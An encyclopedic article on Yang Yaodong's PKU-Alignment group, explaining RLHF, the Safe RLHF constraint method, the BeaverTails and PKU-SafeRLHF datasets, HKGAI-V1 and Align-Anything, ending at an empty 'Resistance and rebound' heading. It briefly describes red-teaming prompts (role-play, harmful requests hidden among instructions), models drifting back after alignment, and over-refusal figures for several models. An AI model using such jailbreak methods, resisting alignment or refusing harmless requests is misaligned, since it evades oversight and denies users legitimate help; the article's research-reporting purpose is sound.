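# Yang Yaodong and the PKU-Alignment group at Peking University

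## Who Yang Yaodong and the group are, and the methods they build on

Yang Yaodong, who signs his English-language papers Yaodong Yang, is an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He leads a research group that works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The group publishes its software and data under the name PKU-Alignment, and says there that it aims to make large language models safer and less toxic. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, both good and bad. Most of the group's work concerns how developers can then make the models' answers both useful and harmless.

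Other researchers know the group mainly for Safe RLHF, a training method that keeps harm under a set limit, and for its accompanying datasets. Its members have also written a long survey of alignment research and run experiments suggesting that models drift back towards their earlier behaviour after alignment training.

### Yang's career and posts

Yang earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London. Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile from his 2024–25 fellowship there, lists earlier jobs at the insurer AIG, Huawei's British research arm and King's College London. He joined Peking University in 2022, according to a biography in AcademicJobs' *Kissing Number Breakthrough*. A careers site is weak evidence for a date, but Boyuan Chen, one of Yang's students, also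 says he began working in Yang's laboratory in 2022.

Two of Yang's university posts are clearly current. Peking University's list of full-time teaching staff, *专职教师*, included him as an assistant professor in February 2026. In June 2026, the university's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences* still listed him as executive director of the Center for AI Safety and Governance, under its director, Ping Zhang. The center brings together computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists to study the risks of advanced AI, and also aims to protect the healthy growth of China's AI sector and develop legal AI products.

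His own laboratory is the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab (PAIR Lab), which he was leading in 2023, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023). Chen still listed the lab as his research affiliation in 2025, and the university was still writing about Yang's research group in March 2026.

His other two research posts are harder to date. The Berggruen profile lists him as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, which shows only that he held the post around 2024 or 2025. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* page also lists him as chief scientist of an alignment center in Shanghai's Lin-gang district. The page is undated, but it is probably a little older than the Berggruen profile because it gives him somewhat fewer citations. It also lists more than 30 million yuan in funding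 for his research, from national and city agencies and from laboratories that the university runs with companies.

Yang is also chief scientist at PsiBot, a Chinese start-up that makes dexterous robot hands and the models that control them. The trade outlet Gasgoo reported his appointment in *2 Billion Yuan, Why Did State-Backed Capital Collectively Bet on This Robotics Startup?* in March 2026, and *Professor Yang Yaodong on the Path to Embodied AI's Breakthrough Moment*, a Deep News item on a brokerage's news feed, gives him the same title. PsiBot (2026) does not name Yang in its product brochure, but it advertises a joint laboratory with Peking University and lists among its honours a win in a 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The company was founded in September 2024, after the competition, so this is presumably the MyoChallenge, a dexterous manipulation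 contest that Yang's team won at NeurIPS in 2022. The academic group and the company therefore seem to overlap, at least in robotics.

### The people who led the work

Yang's name usually comes last on the group's papers, where computer scientists tend to list the senior author. The people who did most of the work come first. Chen's 2025 CV marks who shared first authorship on each of the main papers. Jiaming Ji is named on nearly all of them, and is first or joint first author of the survey, the datasets BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the paper on models drifting back.

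Juntao Dai, who also publishes as Josef Dai, led Safe RLHF and shared the lead on BeaverTails. Tianyi Qiu was a joint first author of the survey and the drift paper, and led a theoretical study of how reward models generalise. While an undergraduate, Chen shared the lead on both the survey and Aligner, a method for correcting a model's answers. Donghai Hong, Kaile Wang, Borong Zhang and Mickel Liu each shared the lead on at least one of the main papers.

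Ji and Dai were still writing papers with Yang in 2026, according to the author page *Yaodong Yang* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational-linguistics papers. Both are now sometimes last author, which suggests that they have begun to supervise others. Dai is last author on SafeMCP, a system that limits which tools an AI agent may acquire by predicting what could go wrong. Ji is last author on a study which found that models that reason at length are more prone to invent details when an image is incomplete or misleading. Qiu's most recent paper with Yang in the archive is from 2025. Chen was in the fourth year of his degree in March 2026.

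The group's most frequent outside collaborators are Yike Guo, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Sirui Han of the same university. They co-wrote PKU-SafeRLHF and several later safety benchmarks, including SafeMT, which tests whether models stay safe when a harmful request unfolds over several turns. Chen Yuanpei, a founder of the company PsiBot, wrote a 2026 paper with Yang and others on household assistants that learn a user's habits.

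### From games and robots to language models

Yang's earlier field was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually chooses the actions that bring higher rewards more often. He worked especially on settings with several such programs, or agents, where the best move for one depends on what the others do. His Peking University staff profile, *Yaodong Yang*, still online in August 2026, lists his research areas as reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems, and does not include alignment.

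Safe reinforcement learning, particularly its constrained form, connected the two fields. Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, such as one point of cost each time a robot hits something. The agent must find the behaviour that earns the most reward on average while keeping its average cost under a fixed limit.

Before Yang's group became known for language models, it built tools for this research, which it still lists at the top of its public code page. Safety-Gymnasium, which the group presented at NeurIPS in 2023, is a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning algorithms. A typical task rewards a small robot for reaching a goal and penalizes it for running into hazards on the way. OmniSafe, which the group described in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, is a software framework for building and running such algorithms, so researchers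 don't have to write each one from scratch.

In Peking University's student profile *Improving Lives with AI, One Question at a Time* (2026), Chen says that before joining the group he wondered whether reinforcement learning, which can teach a machine to win games, could also teach one what people value. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can write a rule for harmful sentences as exact as the one a programmer writes to let a simulator count collisions. Developers therefore have to learn the reward, and any cost, from human judgements.

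### How a model learns from human preferences

The standard way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes late in a language model's training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word at each point in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. A pre-trained model has learned a great deal, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

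Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate good examples, such as questions with well-written answers, so that it responds like an assistant. But these examples don't show how much better one acceptable answer is than another, and they are slow to write.

Developers collect preference pairs. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to clean a bathroom with bleach and ammonia together. Answer A warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and answer B recommends mixing them. A human annotator reads both and marks A as better. Comparing two answers is much quicker than writing one, and people tend to find it easier than grading an answer on a scale.

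The developers then use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single score. What connects the scores to the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave these percentages the same.

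Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below. A larger penalty leads to a stronger correction.

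In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. There is a catch, which is that the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. A language model that chases the score without restraint can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. What the algorithm maximises is

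average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β is a number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one lets it follow the reward model further.

Two features of this recipe matter for the group's work. First, the reward is one number, so an annotator comparing a helpful but risky answer with a safe but useless one must weigh helpfulness and safety in a single choice. Safe RLHF is the group's attempt to separate them. Second, the formula treats disagreement as noise around a common scale. If 73% of annotators prefer an answer, the reward does not distinguish between everyone mildly preferring it and a quarter of them strongly objecting. Choosing the annotators therefore also means choosing whose values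 count.

### Baichuan 2, Pengcheng and Hong Kong's own model

The Berggruen Institute credits Yang with a leading role in the alignment and open release of three models: Baichuan 2, from the Chinese company Baichuan; Pengcheng Naohai 33B, which has 33 billion parameters; and the Hong Kong model HKGAI. Its short profile of him does not show how his group and the developers divided the work. The claim about the first two models rests on that profile alone, but the Hong Kong developers have described their methods in some detail.

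The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) leads the government-backed center that released HKGAI-V1 in early 2025. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *HKGAI-V1* that the developers started from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and retrained all 685 billion of its parameters. Neither Yang nor Chen is an author of the report, though Chen says he played a key role in the model's alignment and release. The group's methods still appear throughout the report.

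The most important of them is Aligner, a separate model that takes a question and an existing answer and writes a better answer. It learns to do this from examples of answers before and after correction. The Hong Kong team asked local annotators to correct answers on values, mathematics, coding and science, and trained its own Aligner on the results. That model then corrected many more answers, which gave the team a large set of preference data for RLHF without a person having to judge each item. The team also used language feedback, a technique from the group's Align-Anything project in which written comments on an answer help improve it.

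Han and colleagues name "Hong Kong's mainstream social values" as the values they have in mind, and give law, fairness and diversity as examples. They tested the finished model against a more specific standard. Human evaluators counted an answer as safe if it was ethical, neutral and compliant with the laws of both mainland China and Hong Kong, and as unsafe if it was controversial, risky or harmful. The standard therefore required political and legal conformity as well as avoiding harm in the ordinary sense.

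On sensitive questions about Hong Kong, evaluators rated 79% of HKGAI-V1's answers safe, compared with 53% for the Chinese chatbot Kimi and 10.7% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's score was that low mostly because, under the definition used, an answer could fail just by being controversial. Kimi gave fewer unsafe answers than HKGAI-V1, 5% compared with 17%, because it gave a stock refusal 42% of the time. On prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving, HKGAI-V1 did worst, with 16.5% unsafe answers compared with 8% for ChatGPT and 6% for Kimi. Han and colleagues suggest that the regional training may itself have introduced new weaknesses.

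The aligned model, HKGAI-V1, refused 13% of 100 politically or culturally sensitive questions, while DeepSeek's V3 model refused 56%. When HKGAI-V1 could also look up documents, it refused none. The team rated all of those answers accurate and unbiased, but it was judging its own model by its own criteria. HKGAI-V1 also scored 88.95 on Beaver-zh-hk, a Hong Kong safety benchmark, compared with 70.41 for DeepSeek-R1, but this result needs similar caution because PKU-Alignment hosts the benchmark. Alignment barely changed general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, HKGAI-V1 scored 90.44 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8.

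Han and colleagues concede that their annotators may not represent the full range of opinion in the city. This is a serious limitation because, by their count, some 20,000 government officers were already using the model through its applications. Guo has still kept to the approach. At the launch of the later HKGAI V3, Finet quoted him comparing pre-training to raising a child, who cannot understand boundaries until taught local rules and values.

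Yang, Ji and Dai have since worked on the opposite problem, which is how to find values that several cultures could accept. In a 2026 paper with Guoxi Zhang and others, they had language models representing different cultures propose guidelines and revise them in turn. Each model scored proposals by how well they fitted its own position and how acceptable they were to the others. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no participant gains by changing its position alone. Training other models on these negotiations cut the measured distance between cultures by 95.53% in the best case. The method comes from the game theory that Yang studied before he turned to language models.

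## Safe RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF: training for helpfulness under a limit on harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators weigh helpfulness and safety in a single choice. Suppose a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught, and one answer gives a workable plan while the other refuses and warns about the legal consequences. Annotators who weigh the two qualities differently will choose different answers, and nobody can later tell which choices were about safety.

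Yang's group collects separate rankings of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in its datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Its training method, Safe RLHF, also keeps the two judgements separate, making a model as helpful as possible while holding its average harmfulness score under a fixed limit.

### How annotators labelled BeaverTails

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from questions that other researchers had written to provoke bad behaviour. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered each question several times, and about 70 annotators labelled the answers in two stages.

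In the first stage, an annotator reads a question and its answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The pair gets the safety meta-label "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. A dangerous question can therefore be part of a safe pair if the answer is good, as when a question about shoplifting is followed by a refusal.

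In the second stage, the annotator ranks several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the helpfulness ranking, the researchers told annotators to ignore law and morality, since "what is important is to get the job done". A detailed crime plan therefore ranks above a vague one. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one, and safe answers that offer advice, facts or legal grounds rank above a bare refusal.

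Before this procedure was adopted, annotators did everything in one pass, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. Annotators and researchers disagreed about sensitive topics such as gun control, and about whether a wrong answer is also a harmful one. Breaking the safety question into categories raised agreement by about 15%. The researchers settled the disagreement about wrong answers by mostly leaving accuracy out of the safety judgment. One example in their guidelines is an answer that describes the events of 6 January 2021 as a Ukrainian election, which counts as safe because the mistake has no bearing on law, morality or anyone's safety.

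BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but only 99,734 are unique, because more than three annotators on average labelled each pair. The unique pairs were built from 16,851 prompts. The repeated labels show that annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62.39% of the time on the helpfulness rankings and 60.91% on the harmlessness rankings. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the rankings are a noisy guide to what people prefer. Ji and colleagues concede that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of values in the data.

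### What PKU-SafeRLHF changed

The group's second dataset has fewer labelled pairs but far more variety. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, along with 166,800 comparisons between answers. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts. The labels now cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs the government or professionals to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

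The labelling also changed. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proposed a label with an explanation, and a human annotator made the decision. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, on 20% of the finished labels, before human inspectors checked a smaller sample. Annotators agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 86.2% of the time. These figures are hard to compare with those for BeaverTails because annotators saw GPT-4's proposed label before choosing their own. An error that GPT-4 made consistently could also get through both the labelling and the first check.

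Both datasets contain label errors, and the group's acceptance rules roughly indicate how many it tolerated. For BeaverTails, the researchers accepted a batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the final threshold was 85%.

### Politics, national security and public order

The two lists of categories differ most on politics. BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics, in which a balanced account of both sides is safe and a strong opinion is unsafe. Examples in the guidelines include comments on the American president and the Chinese government. PKU-SafeRLHF drops this category, along with separate ones for misinformation, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. It adds categories for cybercrime, copyright, human trafficking and public health, among others. Two of the new categories, "endangering national security" and "disrupting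 public order", concern the state.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, endangering national security covers subverting the government, splitting the country and stealing state secrets. Private discussion of "reactionary" topics counts as a minor harm, calling for the government's overthrow without acting on it as a moderate one, and organizing a movement for regional independence as a severe one. Under public order, an organized but unauthorized protest of medium size counts as a moderate harm, the same level as small-scale drug smuggling. BeaverTails had already included encouraging people to join demonstrations in its violence category.

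In one example in the annotation guide, a user who is disappointed with society asks how to protest against the government. One answer describes infiltrating the state and preparing an armed uprising, which the guide rates as a severe harm. The other suggests demonstrations promoted through fake accounts and partly misleading posts, which the guide rates as a moderate harm. The deception would trouble annotators in many countries, but the rule on unauthorized protest applies even without deception.

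A developer who trains on all of this data therefore also trains on a view of political speech that many democracies would reject. The examples show what the researchers asked annotators to mark, but not how often such cases occur. Each unsafe pair is labeled with its category, so a developer who objects can at least filter these cases out.

### The reward model and the cost model

Safe RLHF uses the two rankings to train two scoring models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness ranking alone, using the usual Bradley-Terry formula. The cost model learns from the harmlessness ranking and scores the more harmful answer higher.

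Rankings are not enough to train the cost model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula they fix only the differences between scores, and a limit on harm needs a zero point. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, supply one by adding the safe and unsafe labels to the training loss. If C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer in a pair and C₂ the cost of the other, the loss is

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁ × C₁) − ln σ(s₂ × C₂)

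where σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary ranking loss. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it.

If a harmful answer has a cost of +2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the loss is about 0.49. If both costs rise by three, to +5 and +2, the ranking term stays the same, but the safe answer's positive cost wrongly marks it as harmful, and the loss rises to about 2.18. Dai and colleagues explain the extra terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

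The ranking term also matters, because a classifier can label two answers unsafe but is a poor guide to which is worse. In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with a set of classifiers, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 judged the resulting model less harmful than the original Alpaca in at best 64.5% of comparisons, compared with 82.57% for the model trained with the full cost model.

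### How the limit works during training

What the group wanted was a model whose every answer has a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues judged this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and put the limit on the average instead. The training problem becomes

maximise the average reward, subject to J_C ≤ 0, where J_C = average cost + d

The developers choose d. If they set it to 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower, so a larger d is a stricter limit.

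The algorithm handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily harm counts against reward. It trains the language model to raise

average reward − λ × J_C

and keeps adjusting λ as it goes, using a running average of recent costs:

ln λ(next) = ln λ + α × λ × J_C

Here α controls how fast λ changes. In the third round of its experiment, the group started with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and d = 3. Suppose the model's answers have an average cost of +2. Then J_C is 5, ln λ rises by 0.2, and λ rises to about 1.22. If the average cost is −5, then J_C is −2, ln λ falls by 0.08, and λ falls to about 0.92. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, which matters because a negative λ would reward harm.

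The algorithm also divides the whole expression by 1 + λ, so that the updates don't grow as λ does. At λ = 1, reward and cost each have half the weight. The cost has about 55% of the weight at λ = 1.22 and about 48% at λ = 0.92. These changes are small, but they add up over many updates if the model stays on one side of the limit. The algorithm also penalizes moving too far from the starting model, as ordinary RLHF does.

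### The 2023 experiment

The group tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that was modest even then. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, annotators labelled new answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then trained the language model against both. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the current model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. Some asked the model to play a role, and others hid a harmful request among several instructions.

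On the group's own test prompts, annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful and only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 was also more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the models using Elo scores, which turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into ratings. Human judges put Beaver-v3 about 364 points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a 238-point lead means winning about 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings gave Beaver-v3 a lead of 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

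This is a large improvement, but from a low starting point, since nobody had trained Alpaca to refuse harmful requests. The test prompts also resembled the training prompts, because a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks went into the test set. The results are good evidence that the method worked on a small model in 2023, but little evidence of how it would compare with current safety training.

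A better test of the multiplier is to compare it with a fixed weight. The group tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low weights made the model more helpful but less harmless, and very high weights did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did best, though GPT-4 still preferred the Safe RLHF model. An untested weight, such as one between 2 and 5, might have done better. Even so, the developers would have had to train a model for each candidate weight to find it, whereas the multiplier adjusts within a single run.

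### Does separating the labels help?

The group also asked annotators to label the first round's answers again with a single overall preference. Agreement between annotators was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The researchers also approved fewer of the single labels on inspection. These results support the idea that people find it more confusing to judge both at once. But on the full BeaverTails dataset, agreement on the separate rankings was about 61% to 62%, no better than for the single label. So the gain from separating the two may depend on the answers and the annotators.

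PKU-SafeRLHF has both kinds of label for the same answers, which allows a larger comparison. Ji and colleagues trained three generations of Alpaca on each kind of label and measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

| Model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
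| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The models with separate labels did better in every comparison, although by only 0.4 points for harmlessness on the oldest model. But they were trained with Safe RLHF, while the models with a single label were trained with ordinary RLHF, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from the algorithm.

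### An average can hide harmful answers

The main weakness of Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost, so very safe answers can make up for a dangerous one. Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −5 and a very harmful one with a cost of +10. The average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3. With the settings above, the multiplier would fall from 1 to 0.98, so training would put slightly less weight on harm. A stricter limit makes this kind of offsetting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

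*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation" and proposes Rectified Policy Optimization to address it. The method applies the limit to each pair of prompt and answer, so the answer with a cost of +10 fails however safe the other nine are. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe answers from models that already met the average limit.

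The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, which only estimate harm. In the first round of the 2023 experiment, the cost model put 95.62% of test answers on the correct side of zero. By the third round this had fallen to 85.88%, so the model misjudged about one answer in seven. These mistakes would also affect a limit on each answer.

Sampling adds a further risk, because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. A setting called temperature controls how far its answers differ from its most likely wording. The BeaverTails paper includes several failures at a temperature of 1.0, including a dangerous answer to a question about self-harm. Lowering the temperature almost to zero made the model much safer, but it also makes answers less varied.

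### Guarantees, and what they cost

The 2023 method had no proof that training would produce a model that meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF and uses a statistical framework to prove that the trained model satisfies its constraint with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a constraint but enforces it with a fixed penalty.

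Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that two versions of the method converge to the best model allowed by the limit, and bound how long this takes. They don't use the reward and cost models, because they argue that both can be wrong and become less reliable as training moves the language model away from the answers that annotators saw. Their algorithms instead collect new judgements from human evaluators at each step, which is slower and more expensive than scoring answers with a model.

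A method that ends within the limit may still exceed it during training, because λ takes time to adjust. This matters if people see or use the intermediate models. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that grows without bound as the model approaches the limit, and update the model in steps small enough not to cross it. They prove that if the first model is within the limit, then with high probability every version used during training is too.

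In the experiments, the method kept to the limit throughout, while a method with an adjustable multiplier crossed it repeatedly. The multiplier method came closer to the best possible reward, so the extra safety meant giving up some reward. A bigger obstacle is the number of human judgements the method needs. Halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term of the bound on that number by 256, and another term grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters. For a language model with billions of parameters, the bound is far more judgements than anyone could collect.

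Both 2026 guarantees ensure that the trained model meets the limit developers set, but that limit still applies to an average over the model's answers. The example of nine safe answers and one dangerous one would therefore pass under either guarantee.

### Simpler methods and current use of the data

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing power and careful tuning that Safe RLHF needs for its reward model, cost model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids most of this by training the language model directly on preference pairs. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was an early attempt to add a safety constraint to DPO. A later method, SafeDPO, uses the safety meta-labels to edit the data. It reverses the preference if annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and discards the pair if both answers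 are unsafe.

The same idea has been applied in robotics, the field from which the group took constrained learning. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, point out that small errors in learned rewards and costs build up when a machine takes many steps in a row. Their method, PRESA, uses neither a reward model nor a cost model, and for harm it needs only a safe or unsafe label for each stretch of behaviour, not a ranking.

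Researchers still use PKU-SafeRLHF to train models much newer than the ones it came from. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, used it to train models from eight open families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and compared several ways of learning from it. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much harder to misuse. Both methods also made the models refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and lowered the quality of their answers.

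Suan, their own method, puts less weight on pairs the model already gets right and keeps the model closer to its starting point. It came close to DPO's level of safety without the loss of quality. The same data can therefore produce a useful assistant or an overcautious one, depending on the algorithm. The group released both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF for non-commercial use only.

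## Align-Anything, and the evidence that models drift back after alignment training

The preference datasets behind Safe RLHF contain only text. In December 2024, the group released Align-Anything, a dataset, training method and software framework that extend preference training to images, sound and video. Six months earlier, it had posted a paper on the more basic problem that a model may drift back towards its old behaviour after alignment training.

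### Why one choice says little about a video

Suppose a user asks for a video of a dog catching a ball. In clip A the dog catches the ball, but its legs bend in impossible ways. In clip B the dog moves naturally, but there is no ball. If an annotator prefers B, the label used to train the model doesn't include the reason or show that B ignored half the request. Text answers can also be better in one way and worse in another, but each added modality (a type of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video) brings new kinds of fault.

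*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem by asking ten annotators to compare 100 pairs of answers for each of eight tasks. The measurement was then repeated with language feedback, meaning written comments on each answer alongside the choice.

| Task | Agreement, choice alone | Agreement, with language feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text and image to text | 62.5% | 70.5% |
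| Text to image | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Text and video to text | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text to video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Text and audio to text | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Text to audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

For generated sound, agreement on the plain choices was not far above the 50% expected by chance. Written comments helped everywhere except on pure text, where they made almost no difference.

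### What the dataset holds

The dataset, align-anything-200k, has about 200,000 annotated preferences across the eight tasks. The researchers took prompts from 24 existing datasets, rewrote them with the help of AI models, and collected answers from 27 models. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several qualities and gave reasons. Three qualities apply to every task: whether the answer follows the prompt, whether it obeys logic and physical laws, and how informative it is. Others apply to only one modality, such as natural motion in a video or freedom from noise in a recording.

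The language feedback consists of a critique, which describes an answer's strengths and weaknesses, and a refinement, which suggests how to improve it. GPT-4o (for text and images) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (for video and audio) wrote some of this feedback and helped with the scores. This is a weakness, because Ji and colleagues found that AI and human preferences matched less well once a task went beyond text. They also concede that their 45 human annotators were not diverse enough.

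### From written comments to training

The method first trains a feedback model to write a critique and a refinement for any question and answer. The original model then answers new questions, and the feedback model comments on the answers.

Suppose a user shows the model a photograph of a wet street and asks about the weather. The model answers that it is raining and that a cyclist is waiting at the lights, but there is no cyclist in the photograph. The feedback model writes a critique, which says that the rain is correct but the cyclist is invented, and a refinement, which suggests dropping the cyclist and mentioning the umbrellas. The original model answers again using this feedback, and the two answers form a preference pair with the second marked as better. The researchers then train on many such pairs with either DPO or PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

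The trained feedback model is essential to getting better revisions. With it, AI judges preferred the revised answer in 56.9% to 67.2% of cases, depending on the task. When the original model commented on its own work without this training, the figure was 33.4% to 47.5%, so its revisions usually didn't improve the answer. Even with the trained feedback model, the judges did not prefer the revision in about a third or more of cases, which suggests that a fair number of the synthetic pairs are mislabeled.

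The method still beat training on annotators' plain choices in every comparison Ji and colleagues ran, across seven benchmarks and five open models. On a test of questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 90.03 before training. DPO on plain choices lowered this to 88.20, while DPO on the feedback pairs raised it to 97.36. Gains on audio were small. An audio model scored 6.61 before training, 6.64 after training on plain choices, and 6.71 after training on feedback pairs.

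The headline claim is an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF, which is a poor summary because some of the baseline gains were close to zero. On the video test, DPO gained 0.02 points on a five-point scale with plain choices and 0.28 with feedback pairs, which is fourteen times as much but still a small gain. The comparison also changes both the kind of feedback and the source of the answers. The feedback pairs consist of the model's own answers, whereas the annotators had judged answers from many models, and training a model on its own answers may help regardless of the kind of feedback.

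### Testing understanding and generation

The group's benchmark, eval-anything, tests understanding with 164 questions that each combine text, sound and either an image or a video. In one example, a picture shows a frightened person and the recording contains a barking dog, so the model needs both to explain the fear. Ten people answered each question and listed the key details, and GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the human answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process every type of input, scored 6.11. GPT-4o came second with 3.87. Models received only the types of input they supported, so the low scores partly reflect missing information.

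For generation, the benchmark checks whether a model follows instructions in each modality, whether it picks the combination of modalities that 25 annotators voted for, and whether the outputs fit together. A trained judge model scores how well they fit, and it agreed with people only 66.4% of the time. GPT-4o led overall with 3.96. But all seven models had to call the same outside programs to make images and sound, so their scores for following instructions about images, which were all between 9.30 and 9.70, reflect the image generator more than the models.

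No open model in 2024 could both take in and produce every modality, so the group tested its training method on one combination of modalities at a time. The larger aim of aligning a single model across all modalities remained untested.

### The software, and whether anyone maintains it

The Align-Anything framework lets other researchers run this kind of training without writing the algorithms themselves. It supports more than 25 models and 30 benchmarks, and users can use their own data or methods. The group used it to add image generation to Chameleon-7B, a model whose developers had withheld that ability from the public release.

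Development of Align-Anything seems to have stopped. Around May 2026, *PKU-Alignment/align-anything*, a page on the software tracker beam, labelled the project stale and listed the last code change as ten months earlier. The code is still public, but anyone using it to train a newer model will probably have to add support for that model.

### Safe RLHF-V: a safety limit for models that read images

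Images can make a harmless-looking question dangerous, and older safety datasets captured this poorly. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a model that reads images on one of these datasets, SPA-VL. The model gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of prompts without the images and 10.8% with them. The images made a much larger difference on the group's own dataset, BeaverTails-V, where the rate rose from 3.6% to 27.6%.

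BeaverTails-V separates helpfulness from safety, like its text-only predecessor. It also grades harm by severity, as PKU-SafeRLHF does, because annotators noticed different parts of an image and were inconsistent when they could only choose between safe and unsafe. The training method applies the Safe RLHF limit to these models and adds a bound to stabilize training, which the researchers had found highly unstable. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

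Beaver-Guard-V, a separate filter trained on the same data, classified 85% of test cases correctly, compared with 64% for Meta's Llama Guard. It wrongly flagged 20% of safe cases, compared with 71% for Llama Guard. The test cases came from the group's own dataset, which gave Beaver-Guard-V an advantage, but it also did better on two outside datasets.

### Resistance and rebound

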